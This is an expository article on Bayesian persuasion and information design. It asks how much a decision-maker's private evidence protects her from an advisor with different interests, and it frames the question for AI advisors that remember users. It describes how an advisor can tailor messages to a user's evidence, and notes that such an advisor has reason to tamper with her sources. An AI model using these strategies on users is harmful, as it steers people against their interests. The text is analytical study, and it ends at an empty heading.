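# AI Advisors That Infer a Decision-Maker's Private Evidence and Tailor Their Messages to It

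## How private evidence checks an advisor

People often make decisions on the advice of someone who knows more than they do and wants something different, as when a saver listens to a broker who earns a commission or a legislator reads a study that an industry group paid for. Economists study these situations with models of strategic communication, in which an advisor (the sender) sends messages to a decision-maker (the receiver), who reads them and acts. The decision-maker has some protection because she knows the advisor has its own interests and reads its messages with that in mind. She may also have evidence from elsewhere that she can check the advice against. How much that evidence protects her depends on whether the advisor knows it too, since the advisor could then tailor each message to it. An AI model that has talked with the same user for months may well be able to do this.

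### Beliefs, signals and message policies

The state is a fact that matters for the decision but that the decision-maker doesn't know, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a bank is solvent. Her prior belief is the probability she gives each state before seeing any evidence. A private signal is evidence about the state that she gets from a source other than the advisor. She combines the two by Bayesian updating, which means she multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability that the state would have produced the signal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

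She can treat a message from the advisor in the same way if she knows its message policy, the rule it uses to choose what to tell her. A broker's recommendation carries no information if he recommends every share, but it shows that a share is good if he recommends only good ones. An advisor with its own interests usually does best with a policy between these two, and *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how to find the best one.

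Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. Thirty defendants in a hundred are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run), but he must by law report the full result. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 in a hundred. He does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. In a hundred cases, 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants then get the incriminating result, so a judge who sees it puts the probability of guilt at one half and convicts. She convicts 60 in a hundred, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

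The judge has not been deceived, but the investigation does not make her decisions more accurate. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones, and she would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor, however, gets twice as many convictions as he would under full disclosure. Bayes's rule allows this because it requires only that the beliefs an advisor produces average out to the prior. Here the judge is certain of innocence 40% of the time and assigns a 50% probability to guilt the other 60%, which averages to a 30% probability of guilt.

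### Commitment and cheap talk

The prosecutor succeeds because he commits to a message policy in advance, the judge knows the policy, and he cannot suppress or alter the result once he has it. Economists call this model Bayesian persuasion. In an older model, cheap talk, the advisor learns the state first and then sends whatever message it likes, with no penalty for lying and no way for the decision-maker to verify the message. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) applies both models to the same prosecutor. Under cheap talk he gets no convictions. If the word "guilty" led the judge to convict, he would use it for every defendant, so she ignores him and acquits. Advisors whose interests are closer to the decision-maker's do better. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), which introduced the cheap talk model, shows that such an advisor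 in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies.

Commitment is a strong assumption, though Kamenica and Gentzkow point to settings that come near it. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A school can announce a grading policy and keep to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that an advisor with commitment does at least as well as it could under any other form of communication. The advisor's payoff with commitment is therefore an upper bound on what it can get, even where the assumption is unrealistic.

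Researchers disagree about which model suits AI advisors. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, use Bayesian persuasion, with the AI as the informed sender and the human user as the receiver. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues for cheap talk, because a language model usually writes its advice after it has seen the relevant input and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders could verify. That seems right for present chatbots, but the two models differ less than they appear to. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, studied an advisor that gathers evidence privately and then chooses which parts to disclose in verifiable form. Under general conditions, this advisor does as well as one with full commitment, even though the decision-maker cannot tell how many tests it ran. The decision-maker can also learn an advisor's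 policy without having it announced. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), she infers it over repeated rounds by comparing each message with the state she observes afterwards, and the advisor has to weigh what it would like to hide against the need for a policy she can learn.

### The depositor and the regulator

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, recast the prosecutor's problem as one about a bank. The bank is solvent or insolvent with equal probability. A depositor can leave her money in ("stay") or withdraw it ("run"). If she stays, she gains 0.9 when the bank is solvent and loses 1 when it is insolvent. If she runs, she gets 0. A regulator can find out whether the bank is solvent, and wants her to stay even if it isn't.

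Suppose first that she has no evidence of her own. If she assigns probability *p* to solvency, staying earns her 0.9*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 1/1.9, or about 0.526. Her prior of 0.5 is just below this, so she would lose 0.05 on average by staying, and without advice she runs.

The regulator therefore has to raise her belief that the bank is solvent slightly. It should always say "stay" when the bank is solvent, because the truth then favors staying. When the bank is insolvent, it says "stay" with probability *x*, which it wants to be as high as possible. But she must find it worthwhile to follow the recommendation, a condition Bergemann and Morris call obedience. Her expected payoff from following "stay" is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × *x*, which is not negative as long as *x* is at most 0.9. The regulator therefore says "stay" in 90% of insolvent cases and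 "run" in the other 10%, so her expected gain from staying when the bank is solvent (0.45) cancels her expected loss when it is insolvent (0.45). When she hears "stay", she puts the probability of solvency at 0.5/0.95, exactly her threshold of 0.526. These models assume that an indifferent decision-maker does what the advisor prefers, so she stays 95% of the time.

| Regulator's message policy | How often she stays | Her average payoff |
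|---|---|---|
| No message | 0% | 0 |
| "Stay" in every case | 0% | 0 |
| The truth in every case | 50% | 0.45 |
| "Stay" if solvent, and 90% of the time if insolvent | 95% | 0 |

Full knowledge of the state would be worth 0.45 to her, and the regulator's best policy gives her none of that value. She learns for certain that the bank is insolvent when she receives a "run" message, but she would have run anyway.

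A decision-maker without evidence can sometimes get a payoff above zero. In the model of Yachbes and Tardos, the AI knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, the user wants to guess as many as possible correctly, and the AI wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. When the answers are statistically independent, the AI's best policy leaves her no better or worse off than guessing from her prior alone, as with the depositor. When they are correlated, she can gain, because a message that misleads her about one question may reveal information about another. Even then, an AI that follows its own best policy can never raise her score by more than half. The largest gain Yachbes and Tardos show is about 26%, in an example with six questions.

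### A depositor with a signal of her own

Now suppose the depositor has a private signal, perhaps a remark from a friend who works at the bank. The signal is either good or bad, and it is correct with probability *q* whatever the state. Given the state, it is independent of anything the regulator does.

With *q* = 0.7 and no regulator, she puts the probability of solvency at 0.7 after a good signal, so staying is worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.33. After a bad signal she puts it at 0.3, and staying would be worth 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.43, so she runs and gets 0. Each signal occurs half the time, so acting on her signal alone earns her 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.165 on average, which is the signal's stand-alone value.

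For other levels of accuracy *q*, the stand-alone value is (1.9*q* − 1)/2 when that is positive. It is 0.046 at *q* = 0.575, 0.284 at *q* = 0.825, and 0.45 when the signal is never wrong. Below *q* = 0.526 it is zero, because she would not stay even after a good signal. In their survey of the field, *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) note that evidence this weak does not constrain the advisor either, because evidence matters only if she would act differently on different signals.

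Her private signal weakens the regulator's old policy. Suppose the regulator does not realise that she has a signal and still says "stay" in all solvent cases and 90% of insolvent ones. If she hears "stay" and her signal is good, she puts the probability of solvency at about 0.72 and stays. If her signal is bad, she puts it at about 0.32 and runs. She now stays in 70% of solvent cases and 27% of insolvent ones, or 48.5% overall, down from 95% before she had the signal. Her average payoff rises from 0 to 0.18. This is slightly more than she would earn using her signal alone, because the regulator sometimes truthfully says "run" when her signal is mistakenly good, which prevents some of her losses.

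A regulator that knew about the signal would not keep this policy. Its alternatives depend on whether it sees the signal, can ask her about it, or can do neither. In each case, as long as she understands the message policy, she gets at least 0.165 on average, because she can ignore the messages and act on her signal. She may not get more than that. More accurate evidence raises this minimum, but it can also change how much an advisor is willing to tell her. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies communication games in which advisors respond to better outside evidence by revealing less, and the decision-maker ends up worse off for having it.

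### What an advisor can know about a decision-maker

A regulator might want to know the depositor's signal, her preferences and the way she reasons. All three shape her response to a message, and together they make up her type. Distinguishing them matters because an advisor who learns one may not know the others, and because they protect her in different ways.

A depositor's preferences determine how much persuasion she needs. One who would gain only 0.5 from a solvent bank stays if she puts the probability of solvency at two thirds or more, and a regulator that knew this would say "stay" in only half of the insolvent cases. If it mistook her for the first depositor and said "stay" in 90% of the insolvent cases, she would always run. Such reluctance weakens both true and false reassurance. A private signal mainly weakens false reassurance, since a bad signal appears in 70% of insolvent cases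 and 30% of solvent ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat signals and preferences separately because the signal depends on the state, while the preferences they consider are independent of it.

An advisor can know a decision-maker's signal without observing it directly. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a 2026 paper, considers a human advisor whose client may also consult an AI assistant. If the assistant is widely available, the advisor can ask it the same question and read its answer before the client does. The advisor then adjusts their own recommendation to offset the part of the assistant's answer they can predict. They cannot offset the assistant's influence completely, because they must choose one recommendation before knowing whether the client will consult it. The advisor's loss depends on how far the assistant's answer is from what the advisor wants the client to do, and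 the part of the answer the advisor cannot predict adds a further loss.

The calculations so far assume a depositor who knows the message policy, applies Bayes's rule without error and acts on the smallest advantage. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) relaxes the last assumption and lets a decision-maker choose any action that is nearly as good as the best one. If the depositor without a signal might run whenever staying is worth less than 0.05 to her, a cautious regulator has to cut its false reassurances from 90% of insolvent cases to about 81%, so her imprecision works in her favour. Credulity hurts her, because the regulator will always say "stay" to a depositor who always believes it. She then loses 0.05 on average, which is worse than having no advisor. A careful Bayesian who knew the policy could not suffer such a loss, and Kamenica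 and Gentzkow suggest that where persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be at work.

### Why the question arises for AI advisors

An AI advisor can pick up much of this from ordinary use. In a long conversation people mention what they have heard, what they want and what they find convincing, and stored memory carries this over to the next one. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reported that OpenAI had given its chatbot a memory that combines what it has learned about a user and updates it over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about their relationships on five consecutive days. Personal disclosures increased over the sessions, and increased fastest when the model had summaries of the earlier conversations. The difference was small, and personalisation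 had no detectable effect on many other measures, including how close people felt to the model. A model can also simulate a user, which would let an advisor test a message before sending it. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) simulates the whole committee that sets US interest rates. For ordinary people, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulations based on more than 500 of a person's survey answers predict their other answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the consistency people show when they answer the same questions twice. It is less clear that the simulations capture the individual. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of the same dataset in which accuracy was 76.5% with demographic facts alone and 75.7% with 500 of the person's own answers added. If that holds generally, an advisor will learn more from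 simulation about what people like the user tend to want than about the user's own evidence, which it would have to get from the conversation.

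## Theory: an advisor who sees the evidence

An advisor can best tailor its messages when it sees the decision-maker's private signal as well as the state. Bergemann and Morris call this omniscient persuasion and note that earlier work paid it little attention, although it is sometimes the most natural case. For example, a regulator reads the same newspapers and public reports as a depositor. It may be unable to keep them from her, but it can decide what to release based on what she has read. The online platform in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) is in a weaker position because it never sees the review site its customers consult and has to learn about it from what they buy.

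### Obedience, signal by signal

Let *y* be the depositor's gain from staying in a solvent bank (0.9 in the example), and let *q* be the accuracy of her signal. If she stays in an insolvent bank, she loses 1. A regulator that sees both the state and her signal chooses a probability of saying "run" for each of the four combinations of state and signal, and otherwise says "stay".

| Probability of "run" | Bank solvent | Bank insolvent |
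|---|---|---|
| Her signal is good | *a* | *b* |
| Her signal is bad | *c* | *d* |

The regulator can do as well by recommending "stay" or "run" as by sending more detailed messages. Any message leads her to do one or the other, so the regulator could simply recommend that action instead. If staying was her best choice after each of several messages, it is still her best choice when the regulator replaces them all with "stay". Economists call this the revelation principle.

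She knows her signal when she reads the recommendation, so the regulator has to make obedience worthwhile for each signal separately. After a good signal she assigns probability *q* to solvency, and she obeys if

- for "stay": *qy*(1 − *a*) ≥ (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)
- for "run": *qy* × *a* ≤ (1 − *q*) × *b*

After a bad signal, *q* and 1 − *q* change places:

- for "stay": (1 − *q*)*y*(1 − *c*) ≥ *q*(1 − *d*)
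- for "run": (1 − *q*)*y* × *c* ≤ *q* × *d*

The left side of each line is her expected gain from staying in solvent banks when she gets that recommendation, and the right side is her expected loss from staying in insolvent ones.

Now suppose *q* = 0.7 and *y* = 0.9. A depositor with a good signal stays without advice, so the regulator sets *a* and *b* to zero and always tells her "stay", which gives her no information. A depositor with a bad signal would run. The regulator always tells her "stay" when the bank is solvent, so *c* is zero, and also says it in insolvent cases as often as it can while she still follows the advice. She follows it if 0.27 ≥ 0.7(1 − *d*), so the regulator can falsely reassure her in up to 38.6% of insolvent cases. At that rate, hearing "stay" raises her belief that the bank is solvent from 0.3 to 0.526, which is exactly her threshold for staying.

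| Signal and state | Cases in 1,000 | She stays without the regulator | She stays with the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good signal, solvent | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Good signal, insolvent | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Bad signal, solvent | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Bad signal, insolvent | 350 | 0 | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 785 |

With the regulator's messages, she stays 78.5% of the time instead of 50%. In every 1,000 cases, the messages keep her money in 150 more solvent banks, which raises her total payoff by 135 (0.9 each), and in 135 more insolvent banks, which lowers it by 135. Her average payoff is therefore still 0.165, the stand-alone value of her signal, as it would be without a regulator. But her money is in a failing bank 285 times in 1,000 instead of 150, which would matter to a deposit insurer. She is no worse off, but only because the payoffs already include her attitude to risk.

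The decision-maker stayed 48.5% of the time and earned 0.18 when the regulator did not realise she had a signal. When the regulator knew about the signal and could see it, she stayed 30 percentage points more often and earned 0.015 less, losing all the benefit she had been getting from the advice.

### Everything the regulator could bring about

Another advisor might want something else from her, so Bergemann and Morris first work out every pattern of behaviour that an omniscient advisor could produce and only then ask which one it would choose. Let *R*ₛ be the overall probability that she runs when the bank is solvent, averaged over her signals, and *R*ᵢ the same probability when it is insolvent. Their Proposition 1 is that an omniscient advisor can bring about any pair of probabilities satisfying

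*R*ᵢ ≥ max{*q*(1 + *y*), 1} − *y* + *yR*ₛ

The formula comes from adding up obedience conditions. Suppose *q* is above 1/(1 + *y*), so that she would stay after a good signal. The conditions that limit the advisor are then the one for "run" after a good signal and the one for "stay" after a bad signal. They rearrange to

- (1 − *q*) × *b* ≥ *qy* × *a*
- *q* × *d* ≥ *q* − (1 − *q*)*y* + (1 − *q*)*y* × *c*

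The left sides add up to *R*ᵢ, because a depositor at an insolvent bank has a good signal with probability 1 − *q* and a bad one with probability *q*. On the right, the terms in *a* and *c* add up to *yR*ₛ, and the remaining terms add up to *q*(1 + *y*) − *y*. A depositor with weaker evidence would run after either signal, so both "stay" conditions bind. Adding them in the same way gives 1 − *y* + *yR*ₛ, the same limit as for a depositor with no evidence.

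With *q* = 0.7 and *y* = 0.9, the inequality becomes *R*ᵢ ≥ 0.43 + 0.9*R*ₛ. The regulator chooses the point where *R*ₛ is 0 and *R*ᵢ is 0.43. A short seller who profits from bank runs would choose the opposite extreme. He would say nothing to a depositor with a bad signal, since she runs anyway. If her signal is good, he would say "run" whenever the bank is insolvent and in 47.6% of cases when it is solvent. Across both signals, she would run from every insolvent bank and from 63.3% of solvent ones, and her average payoff would again be 0.165.

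The two payoffs match because the inequality in Proposition 1 is equivalent to a lower bound on her payoff. Her average payoff is half of [*y*(1 − *R*ₛ) − (1 − *R*ᵢ)], so the inequality holds exactly when she earns at least half of [max{*q*(1 + *y*), 1} − 1], which is the stand-alone value of her signal. In this example, an omniscient advisor can therefore bring about any behaviour that leaves her at least as well off as her own evidence would.

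### Why she cannot do worse

That minimum holds beyond the bank example, for any number of states, signals and actions and for any advisor objective, provided the decision-maker knows the message policy and applies Bayes's rule.

For each signal the decision-maker might receive, her default is the action she would take on that signal alone. When a message arrives, she picks the best action given both the signal and the message. She can still choose the default, so after every message her choice is at least as good as the default. Averaged over the messages she might receive with that signal, her updated beliefs equal the belief she held before the message, so the default is worth the same on average as it was without an advisor. Therefore, for every signal and so overall, she does at least as well on average with the advisor as without one.

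This argument does not require the message to be independent of her signal, so the advisor may know the signal perfectly and write a different message for each possible signal. However, the guarantee holds only on average. A particular "stay" message can cost her money that she would have saved by ignoring it, as it does in 135 of the 1,000 cases above.

### Why she gets no more

The argument for a maximum needs stronger conditions. Suppose she has two actions and the advisor prefers the same one in every state, as the regulator always prefers "stay". Some of her signals would lead her to take that action without advice. After those signals, the advisor has no reason to tell her anything that might change her mind, so she does only as well as she would have with the signal alone.

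Her other signals would lead her to choose the action the advisor does not prefer. To change her choice, the advisor has to give her some information, so it recommends its preferred action as often as it can while she still follows the recommendation. If following it made her strictly better off than her default, the advisor could recommend that action in a few more cases where it is wrong for her, and she would still follow the recommendation. The advisor therefore adds such cases until following the recommendation is worth no more to her than her default. She also gains nothing when it recommends the other action, because she would have chosen that action anyway. For each signal, then, she earns exactly what she would have earned without an advisor.

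Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a seller who does this to a customer. The customer does not know how well a product suits her and would not buy it at first. The seller designs a trial that tells some customers that the product is certainly not for them and leaves the others just positive enough to buy. Similarly, a car salesman who warns certain buyers off a model becomes more credible to the rest, and he can use that credibility until they are barely willing to pay. He gets the whole benefit of the information, even though everything he told them was true.

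Under these conditions, the advice has no value to the decision-maker and her own evidence keeps its full value, so she has as much reason to look for better evidence as someone with no advisor. If the depositor could find a friend who is right 82.5% of the time instead of 70%, her payoff would rise from 0.165 to 0.284 with or without the regulator.

### Better evidence leaves the advisor fewer options

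Her better-informed friend would also make the regulator less successful. The table gives the limits for different levels of accuracy, with *y* = 0.9.

| Accuracy of her signal | Most often the regulator can get her to stay | Most often a short seller can make her run from a solvent bank | Her average payoff with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.526 or less | 95% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.575 | 90.4% | 89.7% | 0.046 |
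| 0.7 | 78.5% | 63.3% | 0.165 |
| 0.825 | 66.6% | 36.9% | 0.284 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.45 |

Both advisors lose influence as her evidence improves. Kolotilin found a similar pattern in *Experimental Design to Persuade* (2013), using a two-action model where the decision-maker's outside information is public. The advisor does worse as that information becomes more precise, and better as the information it could disclose becomes more precise.

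The general result is in Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*. They asked how people could behave if they have certain evidence and may also have more. In the case of one decision-maker, let ψ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, π(*t*|θ) the probability that θ produces her signal *t*, and *u*(*x*, θ) her payoff from action *x*. A decision rule σ gives the probability σ(*x*|*t*, θ) of recommending *x* when the signal is *t* and the state is θ. It is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every signal *t*, every recommended action *x* and every alternative *x*′,

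Σ ψ(θ) π(*t*|θ) σ(*x*|*t*, θ) [*u*(*x*, θ) − *u*(*x*′, θ)] ≥ 0, summing over the states θ.

This is the general form of obedience, and the depositor's four conditions are instances of it. An omniscient advisor can bring about a pattern of behaviour if and only if the pattern satisfies these inequalities. The inequalities are linear in the probabilities σ, so the advisor can find its best policy by linear programming, a standard and fast method.

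The definition doesn't include the advisor's aims, so the same set is also useful to an outside observer who knows nothing about the advisor or isn't sure there is one. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris call this the metaphorical use of information design. An observer who knows only that the depositor has a signal with 70% accuracy, and possibly other information from any source, can conclude that she runs from at least 43% of insolvent banks.

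Determining when a larger body of evidence shrinks this set requires a definition of better evidence, which the statistician David Blackwell supplied in the early 1950s. He defined one signal as more informative than another if adding noise to the first produces the second. For example, randomly reversing a signal with 82.5% accuracy 19.2% of the time gives a signal with 70% accuracy, so the 82.5% signal is more informative. Blackwell proved that one signal is more informative than another in this sense exactly when it is at least as useful for every possible decision.

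Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. Suppose one friend learns of half of all insolvencies and always reports them, and another finds proof of solvency for half of all solvent banks and always reports it. For the depositor who gains 0.9 from a solvent bank, the first friend's reports are worth 0.2 and the second's are worth 0.225. For one who gains 1.2, and who would earn 0.1 by staying with no information, the first friend's reports are worth 0.25 and the second's are worth 0.2. Which friend is better depends on the decision, and neither friend's information is a noisy version of the other's.

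Bergemann and Morris showed that Blackwell's order also ranks signals by how much they constrain an advisor. A more informative signal leaves an omniscient advisor with a smaller set of possible outcomes (or the same set) in every decision problem, and only a more informative signal does so. An example shows why a less informative signal never shrinks the set. Suppose the regulator can bring about some outcome when the depositor's friend is right 82.5% of the time, and the friend's accuracy then falls to 70%. The regulator sees the state, so it can generate the missing information itself, pass it on to the depositor and bring about the same outcome with its old policy. It can't do the same when the friend becomes more accurate, because it cannot make the depositor forget what she knows.

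### Which assumptions matter for what

The minimum depends on her knowing the policy and updating correctly, which tailoring makes harder. In the example, "stay" carries no information after a good signal, but after a bad one it should raise her belief in solvency from 0.3 to 0.526. She has to know that the regulator's use of the word depends on her signal. If she thinks the message doesn't depend on her signal, she can end up with less than the stand-alone value.

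Commitment matters less for her protection than for the regulator's success. If the regulator cannot commit but she correctly anticipates how it chooses its messages, she can still choose the default, so the minimum still holds, but the regulator will find it harder to reach the 78.5%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an advisor doesn't need to commit to reporting its results in full. If the decision-maker sees which investigation the advisor runs, and any claims it makes about the result are verifiable, the possible outcomes are the same as with full reporting.

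When an advisor gives advice over several periods, better evidence for the listener can help the advisor instead of hurting it. *Can a better informed listener be easier to persuade?* (Bizzotto and Vigier, 2020) studies an advisor that cannot commit today to what it will reveal later, so its current plans conflict with what it will want to do in future. More informative outside news can resolve this conflict and leave the advisor better off.

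The advisor must also be unable to alter her evidence, because the protection she gets from the stand-alone value depends on the evidence that actually reaches her. If the regulator could muddle her friend's remarks until they were right only 57.5% of the time, the minimum would fall from 0.165 to 0.046, and the regulator could get her to stay 90.4% of the time. An omniscient advisor therefore has good reason to interfere with her sources if it can.

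Finally, an "omniscient" regulator must know everything the depositor will know when she acts. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their judge is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting after seeing the incriminating result, so even a little more information would benefit her. The depositor with a bad signal is likewise indifferent when she hears "stay". If she then gets a second, independent signal that is right 60% of the time and that the regulator did not foresee, it is worth about 0.095 to her. With only her original bad signal and no message, the second signal would be worth nothing, because she would run whatever it showed. A regulator that expected the second signal would change its policy.

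### More actions and partly shared interests

With more than two actions, the minimum still holds, but the advice can be worth something. In their survey, Bergemann and Morris take an equivalent problem and add a smaller investment that earns more than half as much as the large one in good times and loses half as much in bad times. For the depositor, this could be leaving half her money in a bank that pays a better rate on small balances. Suppose this gains her 0.6 if the bank is solvent and loses her 0.5 if it isn't.

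Her evidence alone is still worth 0.165, because she would stay in full after a good signal and run after a bad one. But at a belief of 0.526 she would now rather leave half her money in, and she needs a belief of 0.625 to leave it all. If the regulator counts half her money as half a success, its best policy after a bad signal is to raise her belief to 0.625 when it reassures her, which means cutting its false reassurances from 38.6% of insolvent cases to 25.7%. She then stays in full 74% of the time and earns 0.21. The advice adds 0.045 because the regulator has to give her more information to persuade her to leave everything in than it would to stop her running.

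Partly shared interests can have a similar effect. Suppose one in five insolvent banks is a fraud, the regulator wants depositors out of frauds as much as they do, and a depositor's signal is equally accurate for frauds and other insolvent banks. With only the original two actions, the regulator now warns a depositor with a good signal if her bank is a fraud, because she would otherwise leave her money in. These warnings raise her average payoff from 0.165 to 0.195. She still gains nothing after a bad signal, because exposing frauds makes the regulator's reassurances more credible, and it uses that credibility to reassure her more often about other insolvent banks.

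If the advisor and the decision-maker want the same thing in every state, the advisor reveals everything. Between that case and outright conflict, closer interests do not always bring more information. A depositor with no signal who gains 1.1 from a solvent bank has interests closer to the regulator's than one who gains 0.5. She stays by default, so the regulator tells her nothing, but it has to admit half of all insolvencies to the depositor who gains 0.5.

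Kamenica and Gentzkow give an example in which a lobbyist's best choice is to reveal either everything or nothing. A politician wants to set the policy that is best for society, and the lobbyist, who can commission a study, wants a weighted average of that policy and a fixed target of his own. He does best with a study that reveals everything if the socially best policy has more than half the weight, and with no study if it has less than half. The distance to his fixed target makes no difference, because he bears that loss whatever the study finds. The politician's private evidence does not change the threshold. An omniscient lobbyist, who sees her signal, faces the same problem with different starting beliefs, so she either learns the whole truth from him or relies on what she already knew.

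## Theory: an advisor who must ask or guess

A regulator sees the same public news as a depositor, but it usually doesn't know what a friend at the bank told her. Suppose it knows that her signal is 70% accurate but not whether the signal was good or bad. It can ask her and let its message depend on her answer, which economists call private persuasion. Or it can use the same message policy whatever her signal is, which they call public persuasion, even though nobody else needs to hear the messages. In both cases, the regulator sees whether the bank is solvent and commits to its policy, and it can't pay her to answer honestly.

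### Why she might lie

Suppose the regulator asks what the signal was, and then uses the policy it would use if it had seen the signal itself. It would say "stay" in every case after a good signal, but give false reassurance in only 38.6% of insolvent cases after a bad one.

A depositor with a good signal earns 0.33 if she reports it honestly. If she claims her signal was bad, she still stays in every solvent bank, but the regulator now warns her about 61.4% of the insolvent ones. She then earns 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.386 = 0.514, so she lies.

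To get honest answers, the regulator needs a policy that meets two truth-telling conditions as well as the obedience conditions. As before, *a* and *b* are the probabilities of "run" after a good signal (bank solvent, bank insolvent), and *c* and *d* are those after a bad one. She reports truthfully if

- with a good signal: *qy*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) ≥ *qy*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)
- with a bad signal: (1 − *q*)*y*(1 − *c*) − *q*(1 − *d*) ≥ (1 − *q*)*y*(1 − *a*) − *q*(1 − *b*)

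The left side of each line is her payoff from an honest report, and the right side is her payoff from the messages meant for the other signal. Bergemann and Morris combine the two conditions into one. Let *D*ₛ = *c* − *a* be how much more often she stays in a solvent bank after reporting a good signal than after reporting a bad one, and let *D*ᵢ = *d* − *b* be the same difference for an insolvent bank. Then

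*y*(1 − *q*)/*q* × *D*ₛ ≤ *D*ᵢ ≤ *yq*/(1 − *q*) × *D*ₛ

With *q* = 0.7 and *y* = 0.9, *D*ᵢ must be between 0.386*D*ₛ and 2.1*D*ₛ. The policy above fails because it has *D*ₛ = 0 and *D*ᵢ = 0.614. If the regulator wants to give more warnings about insolvent banks to people who report bad signals, it must also tell some of them to run from solvent banks, because otherwise everyone would report a bad signal.

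She could also lie and then disobey, which economists call a double deviation. With two actions and two states, this doesn't limit the regulator any further. A depositor with a good signal who has claimed a bad one may want to stay when the regulator says "run". But she will never want to run when it says "stay", because that message would persuade even someone with a bad signal to stay. So she can do no better by disobeying than by always staying, which she could do without lying. By the same reasoning, a depositor with a bad signal who has claimed a good one can do no better by disobeying than by always running.

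### Advice that covers both signals

A regulator that doesn't ask a depositor for her signal can still give advice that depends on it, by telling her what to do in each case. It has three useful messages: "stay whatever you have heard", "stay only if you have heard good news" and "run whatever you have heard". A fourth message, "stay only if you have heard bad news", would never persuade both depositors with good news and depositors with bad news.

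Bergemann and Morris prove that these three messages can reproduce anything the regulator could achieve by asking. They can replace any policy under which people report their signals honestly and follow the advice they get. In each state, the regulator sends "stay whatever you have heard" as often as the old policy told people reporting a bad signal to stay. It sends "run whatever you have heard" as often as the old policy told people reporting a good signal to run, and the middle message the rest of the time.

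The old obedience conditions ensure that she follows the two unconditional messages. After the middle message, she stays on a good signal if *qy* × *D*ₛ ≥ (1 − *q*) × *D*ᵢ and runs on a bad signal if (1 − *q*)*y* × *D*ₛ ≤ *q* × *D*ᵢ. These are the two truth-telling conditions rearranged. A regulator that has to give her a reason to answer honestly therefore gains nothing from her answer, and it can look for its best policy among those that don't ask.

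### The best policy at 70% accuracy

In 1,000 cases, the bank is solvent in 500 and insolvent in 500. The regulator can get her to stay in some insolvent banks by sending her the same message about them as about solvent ones, and it wants as many stays as possible for each solvent bank it uses this way.

If the regulator wants the depositor to stay whatever her signal, it has to convince her even when her signal is bad. As before, the message can then cover at most 0.386 insolvent banks for each solvent one, so each solvent bank yields 1.386 stays. If the regulator aims to persuade only depositors with good signals, it can include 2.1 insolvent banks for each solvent one. But only 70% of depositors at solvent banks and 30% at insolvent banks have good signals, so each solvent bank yields 0.7 + 0.3 × 2.1 = 1.33 stays.

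The regulator therefore says "stay whatever you have heard" for all 500 solvent banks and 193 of the insolvent ones, and tells the truth about the other 307. She stays 69.3% of the time and earns 0.45 − 0.193 = 0.257.

| With a signal that is right 70% of the time | How often she stays | Her average payoff | Cases in 1,000 where she stays in an insolvent bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 50% | 0.165 | 150 |
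| The regulator sees her signal | 78.5% | 0.165 | 285 |
| Her signal is hidden | 69.3% | 0.257 | 193 |
| Full disclosure | 50% | 0.45 | 0 |

### Where her gain comes from

She gains 0.092 by hiding her signal, all of it when the signal is good. If her signal is bad, she gets the same messages whether or not the regulator can see it, and they are worth nothing to her on average. If her signal is good, a regulator that could see it would tell her nothing useful, but one that can't has to give her as much information as it would take to persuade someone with a bad signal. In 1,000 cases, she uses this information to get out of 92 insolvent banks that she would have stayed in based on her good signal alone.

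She gains for the same reason that a rich customer does when a shop can't tell who is rich and sets a price that poorer customers will pay. Economists call such a gain an information rent. Her gain depends on the regulator believing that her signal might be bad, because the regulator would stop warning her if it learned that her signal was good.

The regulator does need to know that she has a signal. When it thought she had none, she stayed only 48.5% of the time and earned 0.18. Both do better when it knows she has one, because it then makes its reassurances reliable enough to persuade someone who has heard bad news.

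Evidence too weak to act on can still be useful if the advisor can't see it. A signal that is right 52% of the time has no value on its own and doesn't constrain a regulator that sees it. A regulator that can't see it has to cut its false reassurances to 83% of insolvent cases to persuade a depositor with a bad signal to stay. As a result, the depositor stays 91.5% of the time instead of 95%, and earns 0.035 instead of nothing.

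### When better evidence lowers her payoff

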